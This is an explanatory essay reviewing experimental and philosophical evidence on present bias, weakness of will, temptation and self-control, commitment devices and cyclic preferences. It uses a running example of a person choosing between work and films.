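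Reddinger tested whether this matters. Workers attended three sessions, on a Monday, the Wednesday of that week, and the Wednesday of the next. Each task was to count the zeros in a string of sixteen binary digits. On the Monday, and again on the first Wednesday, the workers divided 360 tasks between the two Wednesdays at various exchange rates. Someone who put off all 360 had between 240 and 720 to do a week later, depending on the rate. Workers earned a bonus only if they finished all three sessions.

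In the baseline group, each worker made ten decisions, each with a 10% chance of counting. Reddinger estimated β at 0.895 for this group, in line with earlier experiments on work. In another group, the workers knew on the first Wednesday that the choice they were making would count, and the estimate was 0.281. If we again assume that the burden of work rises with the square of the number of tasks and that the exchange rate is one for one, a worker with β = 0.895 would do 170 of the 360 tasks on the first Wednesday, while one with β = 0.281 would do 79.

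Keren and Roelofsma had found something similar with hypothetical money. When every payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, the share of people who preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks fell from 82% to 39%. When both payments were distant, the share who preferred the sooner one barely changed, falling from 37% to 33%. So the appeal of an immediate payment seems to depend on its also being certain.

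A β of 0.281 is far below the average in either meta-analysis, and relying on the exact figure would be rash until someone repeats the experiment. But if certainty strengthens present bias at all, the usual practice of picking one decision at random to carry out makes people look more patient than they are in everyday life.

### Tastes that vary from day to day

Strack and Taubinsky object to what looks like the most direct test of time inconsistency, comparing a plan with a later choice, because people's circumstances and tastes also change between the two. Their snack example, adapted earlier to Hannah's tired and fresh evenings, involved a choice between two options. They also give an example in which people divide something between two dates. Although this also shows how large each revision is, the same revisions fit present bias, future bias or neither.

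Suppose Hannah has $42 to spend every weekend. Each Friday she plans to spend $21 on Saturday and $21 on Sunday. On half of Saturdays she spends $30, and on the other half she spends $14. Her Saturday average is $22, which is $1 more than she planned, so she looks slightly present-biased.

Now suppose that her enjoyment of each day is the logarithm of what she spends, multiplied by a weight for how much she feels like spending that day. Her best choice on Saturday is then to divide the money in the ratio of Saturday's weight to β times Sunday's weight. She spends either $30 and $12, a ratio of 2.5, or $14 and $28, a ratio of 0.5. On Friday she knows only that both weights average 1, which is why she plans an equal split. Her value of β depends on what she finds out the next morning:

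| What Hannah finds out on Saturday | Weights for Saturday and Sunday when she spends $30 | Weights when she spends $14 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much she feels like going out today | 5/3 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 | 0.67 |
| How much she will feel like going out tomorrow | 1 and 1/3 | 1 and 5/3 | 1.2 |
| Whether a friend is free today or tomorrow | 1.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 1.5 | 1 |

Each row predicts the same spending, so an observer who sees only Hannah's plans and purchases can't tell whether she is present-biased, future-biased or consistent, even after watching her for years.

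Strack and Taubinsky's result about choices between two options also applies here, and in any other case where a person has a best amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Hannah's behaviour would rule out consistent planning only if she revised her plan in the same direction every time, for example by spending more than $21 every Saturday. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment on changes of plan that found such a pattern.

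Strack and Taubinsky also reconsider the shift from 50% to 45% of the work. The value of 0.82 assumes that when the earlier date arrives, people learn how unpleasant both dates will be, and that neither date tends to be worse than the other. With the same cost function, other assumptions about what people learn and when they learn it give values of β from 0.56 to 1.53. After dropping the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates from *Working over Time*, they find that an average β anywhere between 0.66 and 1.12 would fit.

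Changing tastes and circumstances are hard to dismiss as a minor complication. If changes of plan came mostly from a stable trait such as β, each person should change their plans by a similar amount each time. But Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain at most 2% of the variation in how participants in *Working over Time* revised their plans. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the figure was between 4% and 11%. Some of the remaining variation may be carelessness.

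Wrong expectations could also explain why people put work off. Someone who always believes that next week will be less busy will keep delaying, even if she gives no extra weight to immediate effort. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2021) tried to separate this optimism from present bias in an experiment with real work, by observing how people responded to information about their own past choices. Their results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistent choices, but were consistent with optimism. An optimist changes her plans because she misjudged how busy she would be, so the changes are weak evidence of how much she cares about the future.

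### Delays that are hard to value

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) challenges a different kind of evidence, the hyperbolic curve researchers get by asking people to value money at various delays. Someone who would accept $45 now in place of $50 in six months gives up 10% to avoid a six-month wait, or 19% a year. If she would also accept $25 now in place of $50 in seven years, she gives up about 9% a year. Falling annual rates like these are the usual evidence for hyperbolic discounting. But she may have found seven years hard to think about and settled on a number that felt about right.

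Enke and colleagues wrote questions that required the same arithmetic as valuing a delayed payment but involved no waiting. Instead of valuing $50 in twelve months, people valued $50 that was "shrunk" by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. The correct answer is $50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64. Time preferences have no bearing on this problem, so any other answer is a mistake. Five hundred people answered both kinds of question, and some received real payments for their answers about shrunken amounts.

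They made much the same errors as people who discount hyperbolically, putting too low a value on amounts shrunk a few times and too high a value on amounts shrunk many times. Their implied annual impatience fell 86% as fast with more shrinkings as it did with longer real delays. Their answers to matching questions about shrinking and delay were also correlated, at 0.34.

Enke and colleagues then looked for signs of difficulty in ordinary questions about delayed money. After each set of choices, they asked 645 people how certain they were that their answers reflected what the payment was worth to them. They also repeated some questions. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions and changed their answers in 60% of the repeated ones. Their implied annual impatience was 4.5 times as high for a one-month delay as for a seven-year one when they had doubts, but only twice as high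 when they had none. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, impatience declined only a tenth as steeply as in the others. Another 500 people, who chose between food-delivery vouchers they might really receive, showed a similar pattern over delays of up to a year.

Two further results count against the explanation that doubtful people have different time preferences from confident ones. Individuals gave more hyperbolic answers when they were less certain than usual. Making the questions harder, for example by writing $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" and setting a 25-second time limit, also made people both less certain and more hyperbolic.

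These mistakes can look like present bias. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers about shrunken amounts, they got a β of 0.85, although every payment was immediate. So a study that infers β from the shape of the curve may report a substantial present bias in people who have none. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90% of the decline in impatience. They reached that figure by treating confident, consistent answers as free of error and otherwise comparable with the rest, so it is best taken as a rough estimate. But the questions without any waiting show that errors alone can produce nearly the whole curve.

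### Evidence that survives both objections

Enke and colleagues also moved both payments four or six months into the future while keeping the gap between them fixed. This lowered people's implied annual impatience by 3 to 4 percentage points, for both hypothetical money and food vouchers. Changing tastes can't explain the difference, because people gave their answers in a single sitting, and difficulty with long delays can't easily explain it, because the gap between the payments stayed the same. The effect was no stronger among people who doubted their answers or when the questions were harder. With shrunken amounts, the corresponding change went the other way. So people seem to give some extra weight to immediate rewards as such, though far less than the hyperbolic curve would suggest.

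Even this comparison tests stationarity rather than time consistency, in Halevy's terms. A test of time consistency must also account for changing tastes. Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring both choices against something whose value to the person stays the same between the two choices, such as a modest payment far in the future. They think an experiment by Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, published in 2019, plausibly meets this condition. Participants chose how much work to do for various amounts of money, which they would receive later.

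Suppose Hannah would do an hour of dull work next Wednesday for $15. If she has β = 0.75, she will want $15 ÷ 0.75 = $20 on average when Wednesday comes, because the work is then immediate and the money is not. Her price on the day may range from $10 on a good day to $30 on a bad one, but if she is time-consistent and has correct expectations, it will still average $15. The work and payment dates are the same in both choices, so trouble with valuing the delay between them should affect both prices alike.

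Studies that compare plans with later choices are still some evidence of present bias, even though none of them can rule out time-consistent preferences. In most of these studies, people change their plans in favour of whatever is more immediately gratifying. In a 1998 study by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did so when they could choose again just before eating. Strack and Taubinsky's snack example can reproduce these figures with time-consistent preferences if 38% of people don't know a week ahead whether they will crave healthy food that day and the rest do know. Those 38% choose the healthy snack as a precaution, and most of them later regret it. Any one study could be explained this way, but Strack and Taubinsky think it unlikely that changes of plan would favour immediate gratification in so many studies by coincidence.

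The evidence that present bias exists is therefore better than the evidence for any particular strength. For money, the bias is weak, and many studies find none. For food, leisure and work it is probably stronger, but a β of 0.75 could overstate it if changing tastes and optimism explain part of the effect, or understate it if Reddinger is right about certainty. The evidence for hyperbolic discounting over long delays is weaker. If Hannah's annual discount rate for money falls as the delay grows from one year to seven, most of that fall probably comes from an error in valuing the delay, and it gives little reason to think that how much she cares about the future follows a hyperbolic curve.

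## Choosing what one expects to be worse

Even a reliable estimate of Hannah's β would not tell us whether she thinks she is making a bad choice when she puts on a film. Saying that she chose what she expected to be worse could mean any of three things:

- **Worse by her present judgement:** as she picks up the remote, she thinks that writing the report would be better, all things considered.
- **Worse by her ranking at another time:** she ranked the report above films this morning and will do so again tomorrow, but at the moment she ranks films higher.
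- **Worse in expected happiness:** she expects that the other option would make her happier.

A choice shows weakness of will only if it goes against the person's judgement at the time. If Hannah spends the evening with a sick neighbour, she may expect to be less happy and still think, before, during and after, that she is doing the right thing. If she sincerely decides at eight that she deserves a rest and watches the film, she chooses what she ranked lower that morning, but she does not act against her current judgement.

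### Davidson's puzzle

Philosophers have long doubted that anyone freely does what she judges to be worse. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Donald Davidson traced the doubt to three claims that are each plausible but seem unable to be true together:

- **Wanting leads to acting.** If a person wants to do A more than B and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either intentionally.
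- **Judging leads to wanting.** If she judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.
- **Weakness of will happens.** People sometimes do B intentionally while believing that they could do A and judging that A would be better, all things considered.

If Hannah judges writing the report better than watching films, she must want to write it more. If she then intentionally does one or the other, she will write the report. So she can't freely watch films while judging the report better, yet people seem to do this all the time.

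One response is to deny that weakness of will happens. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that sincerely judging "I ought to write the report" involves giving oneself a command, and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to act now, and is able to obey it, does so. On his view, either Hannah was unable to resist the films, or she meant only that most people would say she ought to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both things happen but hardly cover every case. J. L. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his example, he helped himself to two portions of an ice-cream dessert that had been divided to give each diner one, without snatching or losing control of himself.

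Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Hannah may think that, given everything she has considered, the report looks better. Similarly, a detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Only the outright conclusion "the report is better" guarantees that she wants to write it more, and a weak-willed person never reaches that conclusion. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Davidson reconcile the claims in the same way, by linking judging to wanting only when the judgement is unconditional.

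On this account, Hannah does not contradict herself, but she is irrational. She violates Davidson's principle of continence, which requires a person to do what she judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to watch films, since she will enjoy them, but she judges that reason insufficient given everything that favours the report.

Some people, however, seem to reach the outright conclusion and still act against it. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to stop but is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that he is holding back a final judgment. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) objects more generally that Davidson only rephrases the problem, and proposes giving up the claim that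 judging one option better always means wanting it more.

That seems the right claim to give up, and research on present bias suggests why it might fail. Alfred Mele argues that a reward that seems close can move someone more strongly than she thinks it deserves. Hannah could judge the report worth more and still want the film more because it is available now. But if judgement and desire had no connection, acting against one's judgement would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest on the beach and picking up another. It would also be hard to explain why a person driven by a desire she rejects is weak-willed and not simply compelled. A more moderate view is that judging something best normally makes people want it more, but that nearness, mood or tiredness can interfere without taking away their freedom.

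Some philosophers also dispute the traditional view that weakness of will is always irrational. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always judged that she should finish her PhD in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, discounts these feelings whenever she reviews her decision, and one day quits on impulse. If she is badly suited to chemistry, her feelings may have reflected good reasons to quit that she overlooked in her reviews. Defenders of the traditional view answer that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion. Both sides can be right, since a person can reason badly and still do what she has most reason to do. Cases like Emily's make it risky to assume that a person's judgement expresses her values better than her behaviour does.

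### Judgement that shifts under temptation

Richard Holton offers a different account of what usually happens at eight o'clock. In the morning Hannah resolves to work. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat the contrary desires a person expects to have. When the time comes, she starts to think that one evening won't matter, or that she will write better after a rest. She puts on a film, and at that moment she judges it the better choice, so Davidson's puzzle doesn't arise. Holton would still call her weak-willed, because she gave in unreasonably to the pressure her resolution was meant to withstand.

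Experiments on waiting provide some evidence for this. In a 1983 study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, thinking about the benefits of waiting made people more likely to give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits less valuable. This happened only when the two rewards were close in value, and thinking about a much larger reward for waiting seemed to strengthen resolve. A mild present bias also reverses a choice only when the rewards are nearly equal, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether temptation changed what someone wanted or what she thought best.

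According to Holton, a tempted person notices she is about to give in and changes her judgement to avoid the discomfort of acting against it. Ferrero (2012), reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, finds this explanation incomplete because it does not show why she changes her judgement instead of her belief that she will give in. Temptation might also work more simply, by fixing her attention on the attractive option until it looks better. Under either mechanism, giving in would usually come with a change of mind.

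Holton makes an exception for addiction. Animal studies suggest that addiction can separate wanting a reward from liking it, and he conjectures that in humans it separates wanting from judging. If so, someone who lights a cigarette may think throughout that she shouldn't, and addiction would be a likelier case of weakness of will than an evening of films. But Ferrero notes that Holton only sketches how judgement, liking and wanting fit together in people.

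If temptation works by changing judgement, a good way to keep a resolution is not to reopen the question. Holton thinks this is what willpower does. He cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell to get one cookie or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward did far worse than those who could see neither. The ones who waited longest sang, made up games or covered their eyes, and one took a nap. In Holton's account, a resolution pairs an intention with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation could corrupt the second intention as easily as the first.

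Changes in belief can also help people keep their plans. Koenig, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Weizsaecker followed students' beliefs about how much studying would improve their exam results, and reported field evidence that those beliefs respond to the need for self-control. A student who overestimates the benefit of an evening's work is more likely to do it. So Hannah's judgement in the morning may not be a neutral standard for assessing what she does later, when she is tempted.

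Holton's account also affects how harshly to judge Hannah. If only acting against one's judgement counts as irrational, she can avoid being irrational by talking herself into the film. Alison McIntyre finds this implausible. She thinks that someone who gives in while admitting that she shouldn't is usually more rational than someone who gives in and invents an excuse.

### Temptation as a cost

A person can also give in without changing either her judgement or her ranking. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, treat resisting temptation as costly, so that what someone can get from an option depends on what else is on offer. They describe a person by two functions. One, u, gives the value of each option when it is the only one available. The other, v, gives its pull as a temptation. The value of having a set of options A is then

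U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over the options in A. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. If that is not the most tempting one, she pays a cost of self-control equal to the difference between the highest v available and the v of what she chose.

Suppose that the report is worth 10 to Hannah and films are worth 8, and that the report has no pull as a temptation. What she does depends on the pull of the films:

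| Pull of the films | Report, after resisting films | Films | What she does | What she would give up to remove the films beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | Writes the report | 1 |
| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 8 | Watches films | 2 |

When the pull is 3, Hannah watches films, although she would have been better off with only the report available. Once the films are there, she no longer has that option. She can choose the films, with a value of 8, or the report, with a value of 7, and she takes the better of the two. She could have given the same ranking at breakfast, so she gives in knowingly and without changing her ranking.

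In this model, someone can want commitment even when she expects to resist temptation. When the pull is only 1, Hannah expects to write the report but would still pay to have the films removed, because resisting them is unpleasant. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter who was sure she would write the report would pay nothing for this.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, tested for people like this in a laboratory, using a story as the temptation. She first asked participants to rank sets of options, some of which gave access to the story. She then let some of those who had preferred not to have access choose whether to read it. Between a quarter and a third of participants had rankings that fit costly self-control, and almost all of those who then faced the choice resisted, as they had expected. Some may have wanted protection against a small chance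 of giving in, but it would be surprising if that explained so many correct predictions.

Across five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured how hard people find self-control by how much they would pay to avoid a temptation. The amount appeared to respond to incentives, stress and how much the temptation varied in strength. In *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, participants repeatedly faced an option that offered an immediate benefit but substantially reduced their total earnings, and many paid to remove it. Most people who paid to remove the option or gave in to it did so at the first opportunity, but some held out for a while first, as one would expect if self-control gets harder with use.

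Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting option matters. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* objects that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, Hannah might easily resist a film or a video game on its own but find it exhausting to resist both at once. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations could add up in this way, but leave this out to keep their model close to the standard one.

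When people give in to temptation, the model is also hard to distinguish from changing preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that if temptation is strong enough, a person in their model always takes the most tempting option, and that with a finite number of riskless choices she can behave exactly like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who foresees her own bias. So if Hannah binds herself when she can and watches films when she can't, we don't know whether her ranking changes at eight. We can tell the two accounts apart in cases like Toussaert's, where people pay to avoid a temptation they then resist.

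### Whether people see it coming

A person can expect her choice to be worse by an earlier ranking only if she knows something about her own bias. The most direct test is to ask her to predict what she will choose and then let her choose. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, did this online over three consecutive days. Participants chose how many jobs of typing out strings of characters to do that day and on later days, at wages from 1p to 9p a job. They also predicted some of their later choices. Each extra job required more typing than the last, so 3 jobs meant 6 typing tasks and 13 meant 91. One choice for each day, picked at random, counted. Accurate predictions earned a bonus too small to give people much reason to work more just to prove themselves right.

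Everyone received all their pay on the third day, so on the first two days people could choose immediate work for later money. On the third day, the work and the money were both immediate. This let Cerrone and colleagues estimate present bias separately for work and money. They found present bias for work, but on average not for money.

In the main analysis of 80 people, participants took on 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day than when it was for a later day. They had predicted a reduction of 10%. The predicted reduction was significantly different from zero, so on average people expected to put work off. But the gap between 10% and 14% was not statistically significant, so they may have foreseen the whole effect. The estimates of β for work were between 0.70 and 0.79, while the β that people seemed to expect was between 0.80 and 0.88. The confidence intervals for the expected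 β include 1, so on this measure they may also have foreseen none of the effect.

Cerrone and colleagues also report that about three quarters of participants foresaw the direction of their bias. In the analysis of work, 59 of the 77 people did. But 20 of those 59 were future-biased and had expected to be, meaning that they were more willing to work on the same day than later. Only 39 people, about half of the 77, were present-biased and had expected it. Even this may overstate how well they knew themselves, because the estimates of each person's actual and expected bias came from one model with several shared parameters, and an error in one of those could push both estimates in the same direction.

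Two earlier experiments with similar tasks found much less foresight. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people made choices over seven weeks. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2024) also asked participants to predict what others would do.

| Experiment | β | β that people expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Cerrone and colleagues, work only | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
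| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |

The two earlier studies assumed that people have the same bias about work and money. That assumption probably doesn't explain why those studies found so little foresight, because when Cerrone and colleagues applied it to their own data, the actual and expected β were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.74. A likelier explanation is that Cerrone and colleagues' participants predicted one day ahead instead of a week. People may know how they will feel about typing tomorrow but not next week. Using Augenblick and Rabin's method, Cerrone and colleagues also estimated that individuals understand 26% of their bias, which is still low but higher than the 9% to 18% in the original study.

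Fedyk's participants expected other people to be present-biased, with a β of 0.87, close to the actual average, but expected no bias in themselves. Similarly, Hannah may be sure that her neighbour will watch films tonight and equally sure that she will work. The participants who showed this asymmetry most strongly were also more optimistic about themselves relative to others, both in how much they would enjoy the tasks and in how much time they would have for them.

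These results support the view that people choose options they rank as worse at another time, and that they partly foresee doing so. They are weaker evidence about what people know while choosing. Hannah might wrongly predict on Monday that she will work on Tuesday, yet be fully aware on Tuesday evening that she is dropping her plan. She might also put the report off because she believes she will write it tomorrow, and so not expect to be much worse off.

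### Paying to be bound

Giving something up to remove an option does not always show that a person expects to choose it. Commitment once seemed a simpler test of foresight because an extra option can't harm someone who has consistent preferences and isn't tempted, since she can ignore it. If she gives something up to remove the option, then, she presumably expects to choose it against her present wishes. Klaus Wertenbroch found in 1998, for example, that people bought tempting goods in small quantities even when larger ones were cheaper per unit. Strack and Taubinsky make a similar inference, but Toussaert's participants wanted to avoid a temptation that they correctly expected to resist.

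In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered more than 1,200 gym members contracts that penalised them financially for missing a target number of visits and paid them nothing for meeting it. Many accepted, and those contracts increased exercise. But about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. A person might have reason to fear going too little or too much, but hardly both, so some of the demand must have come from confusion, carelessness or a feeling that signing up for things is good. People who accepted were also not noticeably more present-biased, or more aware of being so, than people who declined.

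When Carrera and colleagues made some participants more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. This makes sense if people had been overestimating how well a contract would work. Suppose Hannah has a β of 0.5 but thinks it is 0.75, and someone offers her a contract with a penalty of 1 unit tomorrow if she watches films tonight. She expects to compare 8 − 0.75 = 7.25 for the films with 7.5 for the report, so she expects the contract to make her work on the report, and signs. That evening, she compares 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 with 5, watches the films and incurs the penalty. If she had known her true β, she would have refused the contract, because only a penalty of more than 6 units would make her work.

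The best-known evidence that people use commitment sensibly has also weakened. In the second study of Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), participants proofread three texts. Those given evenly spaced deadlines did best, and those with only a final deadline did worst. Choosing one's own deadlines seemed to help, but less than being given evenly spaced ones. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker cited this pattern in *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (2016) to support their theory that people plan too optimistically. But *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated the second study with adult participants and did not get the same results. Deadlines may still help some people with some kinds of work, but the original experiment is no longer good evidence that people know how to set them.

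Phone use gives stronger evidence that some people want limits and benefit from them by their own standards. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 Android users in the United States. They gave some users a tool for limiting their future time on particular apps, without paying them to use it. Access to the tool reduced the use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over twelve weeks. They estimate from their model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, and they found that people were partly unaware of these problems.

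This result is less open to Carrera and colleagues' objection, because a careless tick on a form would not produce a lasting fall in use. The limits might have worked partly as reminders, and the 31% figure depends on the model. But people repeatedly set themselves limits that restricted their later use, which is good evidence of a conflict between what they want in advance and what they do on the day. It doesn't show whether their ranking changes, as in Strotz's account, or whether they have one ranking and dislike resisting temptation.

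### Choosing the less happy option

People also choose things they expect to make them less happy. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They described pairs of options and asked respondents both questions about each pair. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

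People chose the option they expected to make them happier about five times in six, and the exceptions were systematic. Even with expected happiness held fixed, the effects people expected on other things, such as their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, helped to explain their choices. Someone who takes the better-paid job may expect to be tired and less cheerful but think that supporting her family matters more.

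These choices were hypothetical, and respondents may have been wrong about what would make them happy. But the study is good evidence that people will knowingly choose options they expect to make them less happy, and much weaker evidence that they think they are choosing badly. Treating every such choice as a failure of self-control assumes that people care only about happiness, which their answers suggest is false.

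There is less evidence for weakness of will itself. The experiments on work compare people's choices with their plans and predictions, and Benjamin and colleagues compare choices with expected happiness. Neither comparison shows what someone judged best at the moment she acted. Sam's remark about the wine is so recognisable that it would be strange if nobody were ever in his position. But we don't know how often people are, or how often their judgement has already shifted, as Holton thinks. Asking Hannah which option she thinks better just as she reaches for the remote might lead her to reconsider her resolution. If she said "the report", Hare could still reply that she was only repeating what other people would say.

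## Whether people's preferences run in circles

If Hannah's preferences run in a circle, then whichever option she picks, she prefers another one, even though nothing has changed since the morning. Her earlier cycle over films, bed and the report came from a majority vote among three criteria. Two criteria can also produce a cycle if she ignores small differences on one of them.

Suppose she is choosing between three jobs:

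| Job | Pay | Interest (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | $50,000 | 8 |
| Museum | $53,000 | 6 |
| Bank | $56,000 | 4 |

Pay matters more to her than how interesting a job is, but she doesn't worry about a few thousand dollars. So she takes the better-paid job if the gap is more than $5,000, and otherwise the more interesting one. She prefers the archive to the museum and the museum to the bank, because each time the more interesting job pays only $3,000 less. But the bank pays $6,000 more than the archive, so she prefers the bank to the archive.

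The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Hannah goes through her criteria in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second, and she moves on when the options differ too little on the first criterion. The rule can be sensible. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' scores differ by less than three points, he hires the more experienced one.

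Hannah's preferences can also form a cycle even if she ignores nothing. Suppose she compares two jobs one feature at a time, scores each difference in favour of the better job, and adds up each job's scores. One step in interest counts for 1.5 and two steps for 3. Large pay gaps matter disproportionately to her, so one step in pay counts for 1 and two steps for 4. Interest therefore wins by 1.5 to 1 between neighbouring jobs, but pay wins by 4 to 3 between the archive and the bank.

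Tversky called this the additive difference model and proved that it rules out cycles only under strict conditions. With three or more features, a person who chooses this way is sure to have transitive preferences only if every advantage grows in exact proportion to the difference. With two features, both advantages must follow the same curve, apart from a change of units. If Hannah instead gave each job an overall score and compared the scores, her preferences could not form a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order.

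### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble *e*, which offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for *a* to $1.83 for *e*. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

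He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who had shown signs of this pattern by taking the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferring *e* to *a*. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

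One participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80%, and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%. Six of the eight participants had at least one cycle in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. He calculated that five of the six violated transitivity by more than chance would explain.

Because Tversky selected the eight participants, the fact that six of them showed cycles is weak evidence of how common cycles are. The selection does not undermine the result for any one person, since the choices in the main experiment were new. Tversky's stated aim was to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles at all. The cycles also depended on the gambles he used. When he gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles, 13 met his selection criterion on the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the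 differences in the chance of winning.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again used a pre-test to select participants, this time 15 out of 36, and set the gaps between the new applicants' scores according to how large a difference each student had seemed to ignore. The students' choices formed a cycle in about 31% of the sets of three applicants. He calculated that the rate would have been about 20% if the students had transitive preferences but answered inconsistently, and 30% if they followed his threshold rule.

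None of these students realised that their preferences were cyclic, and some asked to see the record. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the threshold rule that produces the cycles, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. So even if the cycles were real, it is unclear whether people would endorse them.

### Variable choices

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a cycle in their choices may not reflect a cycle in their preferences. Let p(x,y) be the share of occasions on which someone picks x when offered x and y. Tversky counted x as preferred to y if p(x,y) was above ½. He tested a condition called **weak stochastic transitivity**: if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least ½, then p(x,z) is at least ½ too.

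A person can break this condition without having a cyclic preference. Suppose Hannah now follows only one of her three criteria each evening, and follows each on a third of her evenings. She still ranks films first, then bed, then the report for pleasure; bed, report, films for her health; and report, films, bed for her colleagues. So she prefers films to bed on two evenings in three, bed to the report on two in three, and the report to films on two in three. These majority preferences form a circle, even though her ranking is transitive every evening. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes the same point with a dissertation adviser who meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to where she is teaching that day.

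They propose testing the **triangle inequality** instead:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

Anyone whose ranking is transitive on every occasion must satisfy the triangle inequality. If she ranks x above y on 90% of evenings and y above z on 90%, she must do both on at least 80% of evenings, and on those evenings she also ranks x above z. If she picks x over z only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain her choices. She still passes Tversky's test, because all three shares are above a half. Hannah's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit.

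Mistakes can also break the triangle inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes someone who always ranks x above y above z but sometimes presses the wrong button. She does this 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. Her sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. Mistakes can also hide a cycle, because someone with a permanent cycle who makes a mistake on a third of her choices will choose each option as often as Hannah does with her three rankings.

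| The person | p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has three transitive rankings, each a third of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Passes (1.00) |
| Has a permanent cycle, with mistakes a third of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Passes (1.00) |
| Has one transitive ranking, with unequal rates of mistakes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Passes | Fails (1.15) |

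So neither condition can settle whether someone's preferences are cyclic without further assumptions about why her choices vary.

### The case for transitive preferences

Tversky's statistical test was also flawed. Twenty choices give only a rough estimate of how often someone would pick one gamble over another, so a test must allow for sampling error. Tversky used a standard distribution that doesn't apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities and the data violate any of them. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found only one significant violation. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, other researchers mostly overlooked this correction, with more than 600 works citing Tversky's paper over about twenty years and fewer than 25 citing Iverson and Falmagne's.

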